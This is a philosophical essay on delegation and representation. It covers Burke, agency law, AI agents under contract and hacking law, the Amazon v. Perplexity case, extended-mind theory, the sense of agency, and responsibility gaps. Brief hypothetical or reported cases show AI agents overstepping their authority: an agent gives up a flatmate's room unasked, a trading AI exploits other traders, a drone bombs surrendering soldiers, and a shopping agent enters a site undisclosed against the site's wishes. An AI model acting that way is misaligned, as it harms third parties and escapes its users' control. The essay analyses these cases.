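For centuries people have disagreed about whether representatives should follow instructions (the *mandate* view) or use their own judgment (the *independence* view). The best-known defence of independence is a speech Edmund Burke made in 1774 to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to the British parliament. He told them that their wishes should carry great weight with him, but that a representative owes them his judgment and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He said it would be strange for one group to decide while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, heard the arguments. After supporting several causes that were unpopular in Bristol, he gave up his 1780 campaign there because he was going to lose.

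Germany uses both kinds of representative. Its constitution frees members of the Bundestag, whom voters elect, from all orders and instructions. Members of the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, vote as their state governments tell them to.

Under a strict mandate, a group that agrees on its instructions gets what it asked for, and gets it because it asked. But the representative can't use anything he learns afterwards. If the tenants in Ana's building send someone to demand new boilers from the landlord, and he discovers at the meeting that the landlord is about to sell, he must still ask for boilers. As with Ana's lawyer, the group loses the benefit of its representative's knowledge if it forbids him to use his judgment, but if it lets him, he may do what he prefers instead of what the group wants.

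An independent representative might use his judgment to work out what the tenants would choose if they had heard about the sale. In that case they have effective freedom through him. Or he might do what is best for them by his own standards, whatever they would have chosen. They may be better off, but Barry would call this luck. Burke was sometimes closer to this second approach. He thought that a place could have *virtual representation* in a parliament to which it elected nobody, if members from elsewhere shared its interests. In Pitkin's illustration, Birmingham had no members, but the member for Bristol could speak for its interest in trade. The people of Birmingham hadn't authorized him and couldn't vote him out, so they had neither authorship nor (despite the similar name) Pettit's virtual control.

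Pitkin thought neither side could win this argument outright. Someone who always does the opposite of what his constituents want isn't representing them, but neither is a puppet, because then the constituents are acting themselves. Within those limits, she thought the right balance depends on the issue and on a person's wider political views, such as their view of how much representatives know that voters don't.

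### One vote among a hundred thousand

Even a perfectly obedient representative does what the majority wants, whether or not Ana agrees. Suppose she is one of 100,001 voters choosing between a candidate who will introduce rent control and one who won't. Her vote changes the result only if the other 100,000 split evenly. If each of them were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, an even split would happen about once in 400 elections.

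Elections are rarely that evenly balanced. If support for rent control is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 percent, her chance of being decisive falls to about 1 in 10,000. If everyone knows that 60 percent support it, her chance is practically zero.

The voters together still have effective freedom over rent control if the winning candidate introduces it because most of them want it, and would have left rents alone if most had wanted that. Sen thought only groups can have this kind of power, as with clean air, and Ana shares in it as one of the voters.

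A voter who loses can share in this power too. If Ana votes for rent control and 55 percent vote against it, she would have won had enough others agreed with her, and next time they may. Members of a permanent minority whose votes no candidate needs have a much weaker claim to a share, because their wishes make no difference to policy in any likely election.

Authorship doesn't shrink this way as the number of people represented grows. Hobbes held that when a multitude gives its common representative unlimited authority, each member is an author of everything the representative does, and that people who voted against a ruler must accept his acts as the others must. On this view, if Ana's government starts a war, she is an author of the whole war, though her vote had perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it.

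### Agents in law

The law deals with smaller grants of authority than a ruler's, and it gives the person who makes them more control. American judges often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes its definition: agency arises when a principal "manifests assent" that an agent (the legal term for a delegate) shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is *fiduciary*, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests before his own.

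Both sides therefore have to agree, and the principal keeps a right of control throughout, including the right to give new instructions and to end the arrangement. Hobbes's subjects have given up these rights. A principal has them even if she never uses them or knows too little to use them well.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has told him. This covers details she left out. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, you tell someone to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100 and to make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. He chooses a courier that charges $95 over one that charges $75 because he thinks the first is more reliable. He probably had *implied* authority to make that choice. If he spends $150 without authority, he has to pay the extra $50 himself.

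*Apparent authority* depends on whether the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the representative may act for the principal. Suppose Ana has told her lawyer to accept, without her signature, any buyout worth at least three months' rent.

| What happens | Authority | Does the deal bind Ana? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He accepts three months' rent | Actual | Yes |
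| He also arranges when she will return the keys, which she hadn't mentioned | Actual, by implication | Yes |
| He accepts two months' rent, after she told the landlord that he could settle for her | Apparent | Yes, but he is liable to her for the loss |
| He accepts two months' rent from a landlord who knows her minimum | None | No, unless she approves the deal afterwards |
| A stranger poses as her lawyer and accepts an offer | None | No, but the stranger may be liable to the landlord |

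When the lawyer has only apparent authority, the agreement counts as Ana's even though she had forbidden it. Hobbes left this risk with the landlord, whom he expected to check the lawyer's authority. Modern law shifts some of it to Ana, because she led the landlord to believe that the lawyer could settle and he can't see her private instructions. This is a sensible way to make delegates useful, since few landlords would deal with a lawyer whose promises might turn out to be void. But it means that an act can legally be Ana's even when she has lost control of her delegate.

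### Acts that no agent in law performed

An AI agent can't be an agent in this sense, because it can't consent to the relationship or owe anybody a duty. If it spends $150 when the limit was $100, it has no money to repay the difference. Hobbes's rule also fails here, because it makes the actor answer for unauthorized bargains, and an AI agent can't answer for anything.

It isn't always clear who the principal is, either. *Agents Aren't Agents* goes through several cases. If you ask a chatbot to look up cheap flights, there is no agency relationship, because the chatbot does nothing that affects anyone else. If you ask an airline's own AI agent to book you a flight, you are the third party. If an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, uses AI to pitch your novel to hundreds of publishers, your agent is the company. The paper rejects the idea that the AI could be the company's *subagent*, because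 subagents must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed them. It concludes that the company should count as the agent and take full responsibility for what its AI does, but warns that providers often use their terms of service to narrow the duties they would owe.

Courts and legislators can leave these puzzles unsolved by treating the AI as a tool. The *Restatement* comments that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and that programs are instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person knew what it did or reviewed the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that it wasn't responsible for a chatbot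 that had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which binds people only where a state enacts it, lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. That person can't disown the action merely because the outcome was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

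Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Under the Model Law, the purchase would count as the user's own. The shop would have to honour a refund request only if it should have realised that the user hadn't expected to pay so much. A shop that regularly sells expensive eggs might have no reason to suspect this.

When the law treats an AI as a tool, its user can be bound by acts that wouldn't bind her if a human delegate had done them. Suppose Ana's AI agent accepts two months' rent although she set a minimum of three. If a lawyer did this without apparent authority, she could reject the deal. Under the Model Law, the deal is hers because she used the system to negotiate, unless her landlord should have seen that something was wrong. Other laws and the terms of service determine whether she can recover the missing month's rent from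 the AI's provider. The rule gives landlords certainty and gives users a reason to set firm limits in the software, but it doesn't show that Ana had any power over the terms.

### May a user send an AI agent to a website?

Many website operators let customers log in but forbid automated access in their terms of service, and they try to block AI agents that visit anyway. They don't accept that an agent may use any site its user can, even if the law treats the agent's acts as the user's own.

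Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue for a strong presumption in the user's favour. They point out that delegating an entitlement doesn't create a new one, because the delegate only exercises what the principal already has. They compare an AI agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, since blocking the surrogate means blocking the patient. They also compare it to a web browser, which websites shouldn't choose for their visitors.

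One difficulty is that many entitlements are personal. A gym can refuse to let a friend use a member's card, even though the member has paid for the month. Pattison and colleagues reply that such rules stop the friend from getting something he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an AI agent doesn't want to use the gym. This is a good reply about the AI itself, but its provider does benefit, since people pay for agents that can shop and book things for them.

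The comparison with patients is weaker because an unconscious patient can make no decisions without a surrogate, while a customer whose AI agent can't enter a shop's website can usually still shop there without it. The comparison is much closer for someone whose disability prevents her from using the site. She would be like Sen's woman who can't leave her house, if the landlord also refused to let her helper in.

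*Delegation Rights* argues on economic grounds for *certified delegation*, under which a website must admit AI agents that meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest. Users spend time setting up an agent, and developers spend money adapting it to a particular website. Both will invest less if the website's owner can later shut the agent out or demand payment for letting it in. But an unconditional right to delegate would give developers too little reason to prevent harm to the website and its other users. The paper considers the case for leaving control to the platform stronger where other people's privacy is at stake, as in a closed social network.

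Platforms want to decide for themselves partly because agents can complicate fraud detection and increase the load on servers. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent answering one request may generate twenty times as much traffic as a person would. Pattison and colleagues accept server costs, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as grounds for restrictions if no milder measure would work. They don't accept protecting a company's own AI agent from competition, and they doubt that lost advertising is a good enough reason, since people may already use ad blockers.

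A lot of money depends on that last point. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity, an AI company whose browser Comet includes a shopping assistant, told a court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. Perplexity's spokesperson also said that if a store let people hire only personal shoppers who worked for the store, they would be getting "a sales associate" rather than a personal shopper, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cries Foul Over Perplexity's Shady Tactics in AI Shopping*.

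### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI off the site, but the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped there anyway without identifying itself as an AI. In March 2026 a district judge thought the question was close but ordered Perplexity to stop, because Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A higher court suspended that order during the appeal.

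The appeal depended on whose act it is when the assistant enters a customer's account. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that after the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon argued that Perplexity should be held responsible for these visits because its servers direct them. Perplexity replied that software has no intent apart from what the user tells it to do. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June, another judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters, and said that much depended on choosing the right analogy.

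On 4 August the court sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, which means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. The person who accessed Amazon was therefore the user, with the assistant's help. The court also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains.

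This result is narrower than a right to delegate. The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and it sent the case back to the district court. It interpreted the word "access" in one statute and a similar California one, and left open claims under other laws. Its reasoning also depends on how the software works. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting their own servers directly to other companies' websites. An AI agent that ran on its provider's computers might therefore be treated differently, even if the customer had typed the same request and cared just as much about the result.

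The court didn't need to ask how much control the user had. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), a software industry trade group complained that the judges had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control over its assistant, and that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does. The complaint has some merit, because the user chooses the goal but the servers determine every click. Treating the access as hers therefore attributes it to her without establishing that she controlled it.

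Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, Yona notes. On 10 September the court turned down Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then relied more on contracts. On the evening of 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day it filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that both moves rely on contract law, and that Amazon compares AI shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself. Pattison and colleagues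 would agree with that objection, since they think agents should have to identify themselves, but they also think platforms should have to disclose which agents they block. Each duty is hard to accept without the other. For instance, a website with unlimited discretion can easily shut out an agent that identifies itself.

In August, the appeals court thought that Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking law, because the access was the user's own. By the same logic, if a user is the one who enters a site when her AI agent does, she may also be the one who breaks its terms. Consistent with this, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A user has no right to enter the site just because the access counts as her own, and Amazon can still close her account.

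## Can a tool or an AI be part of the person who uses it?

When the appeals court called Perplexity's assistant a tool, it meant that the customer was the one who entered the shop. Some philosophers go further and claim that certain tools are literally part of the people who use them. If Ana's AI agent were part of her in the way her memory is, its abilities would already be hers, and nobody would have to explain how they come to count as hers.

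### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head or press a button that turns it on the screen. A quarter turn takes about a second in the head and about 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise work out in their heads. If a brain implant turned the shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count that as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside her skull.

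The general rule, which philosophers call the *parity principle*, is that part of the world is part of a person's thinking when it does a job we would readily count as thinking if it were done in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then apply this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opened the notebook. They think that saying Otto only believed that the notebook contained the address adds a pointless step, as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

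Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it, rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, but they are less sure that this is necessary. A guidebook he consulted once would not qualify, and they thought the internet probably wouldn't either for most people. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but they don't think this matters, since Inga can't use her memory while asleep.

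### From an extended mind to an extended agent

If Otto's beliefs are part of who he is, and some of them are in the notebook, then Otto himself extends beyond his skin. Clark and Chalmers accept this, and want us to "see agents themselves as spread into the world". A reader could accept that some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook but deny that the notebook is part of Otto, arguing that storing what someone believes is different from being part of the agent who acts.

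If a tool is part of the person who uses it, then it is not a delegate. Sen asks whether a delegate acts because of what the principal would have chosen. That question doesn't apply to Ana's memory, because there is no second party. If she always carries a diary of the damp and argues her own case from it, then on this view she argues it alone.

Counting a tool as part of a person would also change what counts as harming them. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, burning Otto's notebook would be more like injuring him than destroying his property. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues similarly that a company that disrupts a chatbot people are reasoning with needs a justification proportionate to what they lose. The paper holds that this is so even if the AI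 only supports their thinking and is not part of it, so users can complain about a sudden shutdown without first showing that the AI was part of them.

Calling an AI assistant part of Ana would not make her independent of the company that runs it. If the assistant is part of her mind, a company that can rewrite it overnight could change what she believes while she sleeps. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes an entry that somebody else has slipped into his notebook, but they leave the question open. Pettit's worry about favour-dependence would therefore remain, and it would be more alarming because the company would have access to Ana herself, not just to someone who works for her.

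### The coupling objection

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being *coupled*, or closely connected, to something doesn't make it part of you. A sailor constantly adjusts to the wind, and the wind determines how fast she goes, but it isn't part of her. Adams and Aizawa mock the opposing view by imagining a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that ink marks have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts don't need anyone to interpret them. Otto's note would therefore lack the meaning of its own that Inga's memory has.

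In his reply to their essay, published with it in *The Extended Mind* (Menary 2010), Clark says that nobody thinks the pencil does arithmetic by itself. He adds that a single neuron doesn't think either, but it belongs to a system that does. In his view, coupling matters because it can give an object a role in such a system.

This is a good answer to the joke about the pencil, but Clark still has to explain which roles count. The parity principle can't settle that alone, because we can apply it only if we already know what we would call thinking if it happened in the head. In *Where is my mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned whether minds literally have parts. If they don't, it makes little sense to ask whether a notebook is one of them.

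The question of Otto's power may not depend on who is right. Adams and Aizawa can agree that Otto is able to get to the museum, but only with the notebook. They can also credit this ability to him, because the notebook has no aims and makes no decisions, so there is no one else to credit. The extended-mind view would matter more for a device that does make decisions, if such a device could count as part of its user's mind.

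### Acting through a proxy

Kirk Ludwig's "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014) offers a different account of how one party's act can be another's. When a company's spokesperson announces a merger, the company has announced it, because the people concerned accept that whatever she says in that role counts as the company's announcement. If a passer-by read out the same words, they would not count as the company's announcement.

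The same account fits Ana's lawyer when he signs for her under her authorization. He is still a separate person, with opinions and a mortgage of his own, and she could have hired him that morning. Otto's notebook needed long use to become part of him, if it ever did, but it would work just as well if nobody else knew about it. A proxy needs other people to recognise the role. (The psychologist Albert Bandura also used the phrase "proxy agency", but for getting other people to act on one's behalf.)

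Ferreira similarly treats AI systems as separate from their users, even an assistant that is always present, perceives what its user perceives, and works out what matters to her. Ferreira calls this "symbiotic" agency but classifies it as a kind of delegation, because the assistant acts under a mandate that the user can revoke. Ana can't dismiss her own memory in this way, which is one reason to think that an assistant she could dismiss is not part of her.

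Ludwig's account explains why the lawyer's signature counts as Ana's, but it doesn't require the lawyer to have signed what she wanted. As with Hobbes's ruler, an act can be hers in this sense even if her wishes had no influence on it.

### A cane, a calculator, an assistant and an AI agent

The conditions for Otto's notebook give different results for different devices.

| Device | Always at hand? | Does she accept its results without checking? | Who decides the next step? |
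| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A blind person's cane | Yes, when she is out | Yes | She does |
| Calculator | Yes, if it is on her phone | Usually | She does |
| Personalized assistant | Yes, while the service runs | For familiar matters | She does, often from its suggestions |
| AI agent that plans alone | Yes, while the service runs | Only if she takes a risk | The AI agent |

A cane is the easiest tool to count as part of the person who uses it. An experienced user notices the kerb and pays no attention to the handle, and the cane goes only where she moves it. A calculator is nearly as easy to count. Clark and Chalmers thought that a calculator would belong to a person's basic mental equipment if it were always there when needed. It doesn't matter whether she could do the sum without it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, point out that someone who can do a long multiplication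 in her head may still extend her thinking by using a pen.

A personalized AI assistant might also count as part of the person who uses it. It has a record of when Ana first complained about the damp, and she relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a person's beliefs could be in her secretary or her accountant, if she trusted and relied on them enough. So an assistant could count as part of Ana even if it had a mind of its own. But a secretary who holds some of Ana's beliefs also has her own aims, and could use what she knows against Ana.

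Smart and colleagues raise a further difficulty, the *agency problem*. They built "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a searchable store of 58 of his publications. When a user asks a question, a separate program searches the store and passes the results to the model. Otto opens his notebook himself because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the model only receives what the program gives it. The lead author concludes from this that the store is probably not part of an extended model, though the three authors disagree about how much this matters.

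They also imagine that someone called George looks things up for Otto, either when Otto asks or by watching him and anticipating what he needs. They think Otto might still have an extended mind in either case. On that view, an assistant that finds an old letter before Ana thinks to ask for it could be part of her extended mind.

An AI agent that negotiates all night is harder to count as part of Ana. She starts it, but it then reads, judges and answers the landlord's replies without her. Smart and colleagues ask why Digital Andy's program should count as part of the model, rather than the model as part of the program, since every exchange begins and ends with the program. Ana's case raises the same awkward question. If the agent wakes her at three in the morning to ask what her deposit was, then carries on, she seems to be a source of information in its routine more than it is a part of hers.

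### More useful, less like a part of her

The features that make an AI agent more useful than a notebook also make it less like a part of Ana. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that agents can have to different degrees: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. An AI agent has most of these capacities, while a cane has none.

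AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. According to its developers, it got better as they removed human input. If a chess player could consult it during a game, it would help her most by suggesting moves she would never have thought of, but those moves are also the hardest to describe as her own.

One could reply that much of a person's own body works like this. When Ana wants to catch a ball, her nervous system selects the muscles to use. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre observed at a symposium that people still assign AI agents their goals (reported in Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). If Ana sets the goal, perhaps the AI agent only supplies the means, as her nervous system does.

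The comparison shows that something can make unsupervised decisions and still be part of Ana. But her nervous system learned to catch from her own attempts, and nobody else gives it instructions. A company trained the AI agent, mostly on other people's writing, and can change its behaviour at any time. Unlike her muscles, the agent also has to settle matters that Ana would want to decide for herself, such as whether to mention that she might move out, or how to choose between her flat and three months' rent.

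### Clark on generative AI

Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that generative AI can in principle become part of a person's extended mind, but that people will need *extended cognitive hygiene*, his term for habits that ensure the thinking they hand over improves their own rather than degrades it. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark predicted that people would soon "routinely extend" their minds with more personalized AI.

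*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that generative AI fails the original conditions because it is too capable. Otto can automatically accept what is in his notebook because he put it all there, but a sensible user has to assess the new material an AI composes. The paper therefore separates *constitutive* extension, as with the notebook, from *adaptive* extension, where the user has to judge each time how far to trust the system.

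If Ana accepts every letter the AI agent drafts, she meets Clark and Chalmers's condition, but only by giving up the checks that protect her from its mistakes. Reading each letter critically, as Clark's advice about hygiene seems to recommend, means treating it as somebody else's work. Clark could answer that people also question their own memories when something seems wrong, so automatic acceptance need only be the default. That is a reasonable reading of the condition, but it is better suited to an assistant that recalls dates than to one that proposes settlements.

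A medical experiment shows that having access to an AI is different from thinking with it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76 percent for doctors who could use GPT-4, 74 percent for doctors without it, and 92 percent for the model alone. If the model had worked like part of the doctors' minds, we would expect those who had it to score much closer to 92. The figures are out of date because current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but a more capable model wouldn't necessarily help doctors who ignored its advice.

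Other critics worry that AI replaces thinking instead of extending it. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that AI is likely to replace students' thinking and may reduce their mental activity. *Doom Researching* contrasts a researcher who has an AI find a reference with one who has it decide which questions matter. *Is it Me?* (2026), a paper on AI avatars in virtual reality, says that AI agents that speak for their users displace the users' authorship and decision-making.

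*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins its title term for something between intention and extension, and illustrates it with drawing and writing. Suppose Ana types "I would like" in a letter and an AI completes the sentence with "to leave by March". She had no wish about March before, but the date looks sensible and she keeps it. A notebook could only have reminded her of a wish she already had, whereas the AI helped to form this one. We therefore can't explain why the letter is hers by saying that it matches what she wanted.

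### How much control people feel

Psychologists study the *sense of agency*, which is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. They can ask people directly how much control they had, or measure it through *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive the time between a deliberate action and its clear effect as shorter than it was. When people don't feel responsible, this shortening disappears or reverses.

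Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both methods in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In their second experiment, 47 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds they chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, a synthetic voice announced the direction before the ghost moved.

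People underestimated the time between pressing a key and hearing the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, after an adjustment for its true length. They showed no such effect for the time between the voice and the ghost's movement, whichever key they had pressed. By this measure, they felt that they had made the computer respond, but not that they had moved the ghost. But when the researchers asked them directly, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction. If they had pressed the space bar, they mostly said they had not caused it, even when they won points.

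Those answers were accurate. With the arrow keys, the ghost would have gone the other way if the player had wanted it to, which is roughly what Sen and Pettit look for. With the space bar, a player won points only by luck. The time estimates didn't reflect this difference.

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 43 students did a task in which a computer inflated balloons on a screen. They earned money for each pump, but lost what they had earned from a balloon if it burst. The students could always stop the inflation, and only the way it started varied.

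| How the inflation started | Average feeling of control, out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| The student chose the key and the moment | 5.12 |
| The student chose the moment, and the computer named the key | 4.58 |
| The computer named the key and gave the student two seconds to press it | 4.10 |
| The computer started by itself | 3.77 |

The students felt steadily less in control as automation increased, although they always decided when to stop, and that decision determined their earnings. Didion and colleagues cite earlier work with the same pattern, including a study in which a lot of help from a computer made people feel less in control even when it helped them reach their goals.

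A dependable system may restore some of the feeling that automation takes away, perhaps because people can better predict what will happen. In another experiment by Chen and Zhang, 51 students could see a warning before a balloon burst. Their average rating rose from 3.46 when the warning appeared in 20 percent of rounds to 3.91 when it appeared in 80 percent.

These experiments used simple programs that didn't plan anything. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* predicts that a highly personalized AI would be different, because its choices would fit the user's intentions so well that they would feel like her own. Her sense of agency would then stay high as the AI took over more of the work, and drop only at very high levels of automation. While it stayed high, she might overlook harm. The paper's hypothetical example is an investor whose AI trades just as she would, until it starts to exploit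 less-informed traders and she mistakes this for her own skill. The prediction has not yet been tested.

Interviews with people who had configured AI companions suggest that personalization can also have the opposite effect. One woman in *A Life of Its Own* (2026) had set her companion to wake up on a schedule. She once mentioned that she regretted not attending a particular school, and after its next wake-up the companion searched the school's website. She knew she had set the schedule, but she credited the companion with choosing what to do. People may want a companion to seem like a separate person, though, so Ana might feel differently about an agent that writes letters in her name.

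### Why the feeling doesn't prove control

People can feel in control of things they don't control. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and others, in which a participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides while someone behind her reached through the sleeves. Participants reported feeling some control over the other person's arms, especially if they heard each movement announced beforehand. Gamblers make a similar mistake when they bet more because they start the bet themselves, although this doesn't change the odds.

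Using AI can also mislead people about what they are achieving. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a trial in which 16 experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, but the developers misjudged their own work, which they knew well.

Chen and Zhang's balloon experiment shows the opposite error, since the students felt less in control but could still stop. Researchers also disagree about how much can be learned from the indirect measures. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, notes doubts about whether these measures predict what happens to users, and uses a questionnaire instead.

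If Ana's AI agent writes in her style and wins the buyout she wanted, she may feel as though she had done it herself. She would feel the same if the agent always pushed for buyouts, whatever she wanted. To find out whether the agent responds to her wishes, she could tell it in a practice run that she wants to stay and see whether its letters change.

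## Can power and responsibility for an AI's acts come apart?

If the letters do change, Ana has some power over her dispute even while she sleeps, but that doesn't settle whether she is to blame for what the agent does in the night. In one deal, for example, the agent gives up her flatmate's room without telling her. Ana hadn't asked for this, and the company that trained the agent has never heard of the flatmate. Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when no person is fully answerable for a harm that an autonomous system causes.

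### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) began *The responsibility gap* with ordinary machines, arguing that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, who can then predict what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

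Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, and that the vehicle chose its route using experience it gathered on Mars.

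Matthias also thought that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make mistakes. A lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower has to experiment, and it might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its makers may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but they can't predict what the system will do on a given day.

The full argument also has to rule out blaming the machine:

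1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody can control or foresee the particular acts of a machine that goes on learning while it works.
3. So no person is responsible for those acts.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So when such an act does harm, nobody is answerable for it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defended the fourth step. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Officers are held responsible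 for shells that land off target, but this weapon chose the target itself. To hold the aircraft responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, so it would have to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. We should then mourn its loss as we mourn a soldier's, and that would undermine armies' aim of losing fewer soldiers by using such weapons.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't control them, but don't understand enough to answer for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because an army owes its enemies at least a person who answers for killing them. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that person is and what the reasons were. Matthias starts from much the same premises but thinks that people will not give up learning machines, so morality and law will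 have to adapt.

The second step is the weakest. Many people could foresee that an agent with permission to trade anything in the flat might trade something that isn't Ana's, even though nobody can foresee which letter it will write at three in the morning. Matthias considered a reply of this kind and rejected it, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. That doesn't seem a good enough reason to reject it, since a manufacturer who knows that 3 lifts in 100 perform badly can decide whether to sell them and can answer for that decision. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer who failed to warn buyers of the dangers might be responsible for selling the lifts.

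### Is anyone missing?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand somebody to blame, and no responsible person is missing.

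People also hold one another responsible, though they lack full knowledge and control all the time. *Find the Gap* points out that if a lack of either removed all responsibility, we could make no sense of responsibility among human beings. The paper agrees with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, but objects that he doesn't explain what justifies them. Its own justification is that holding people responsible helps to make them responsible. If Ana's flatmate blames her for the loss of his room, she may set stricter limits next time. This justifies blaming her only if stricter limits would have helped.

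Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but we can't blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. The two halves of the definition therefore can't both be true.

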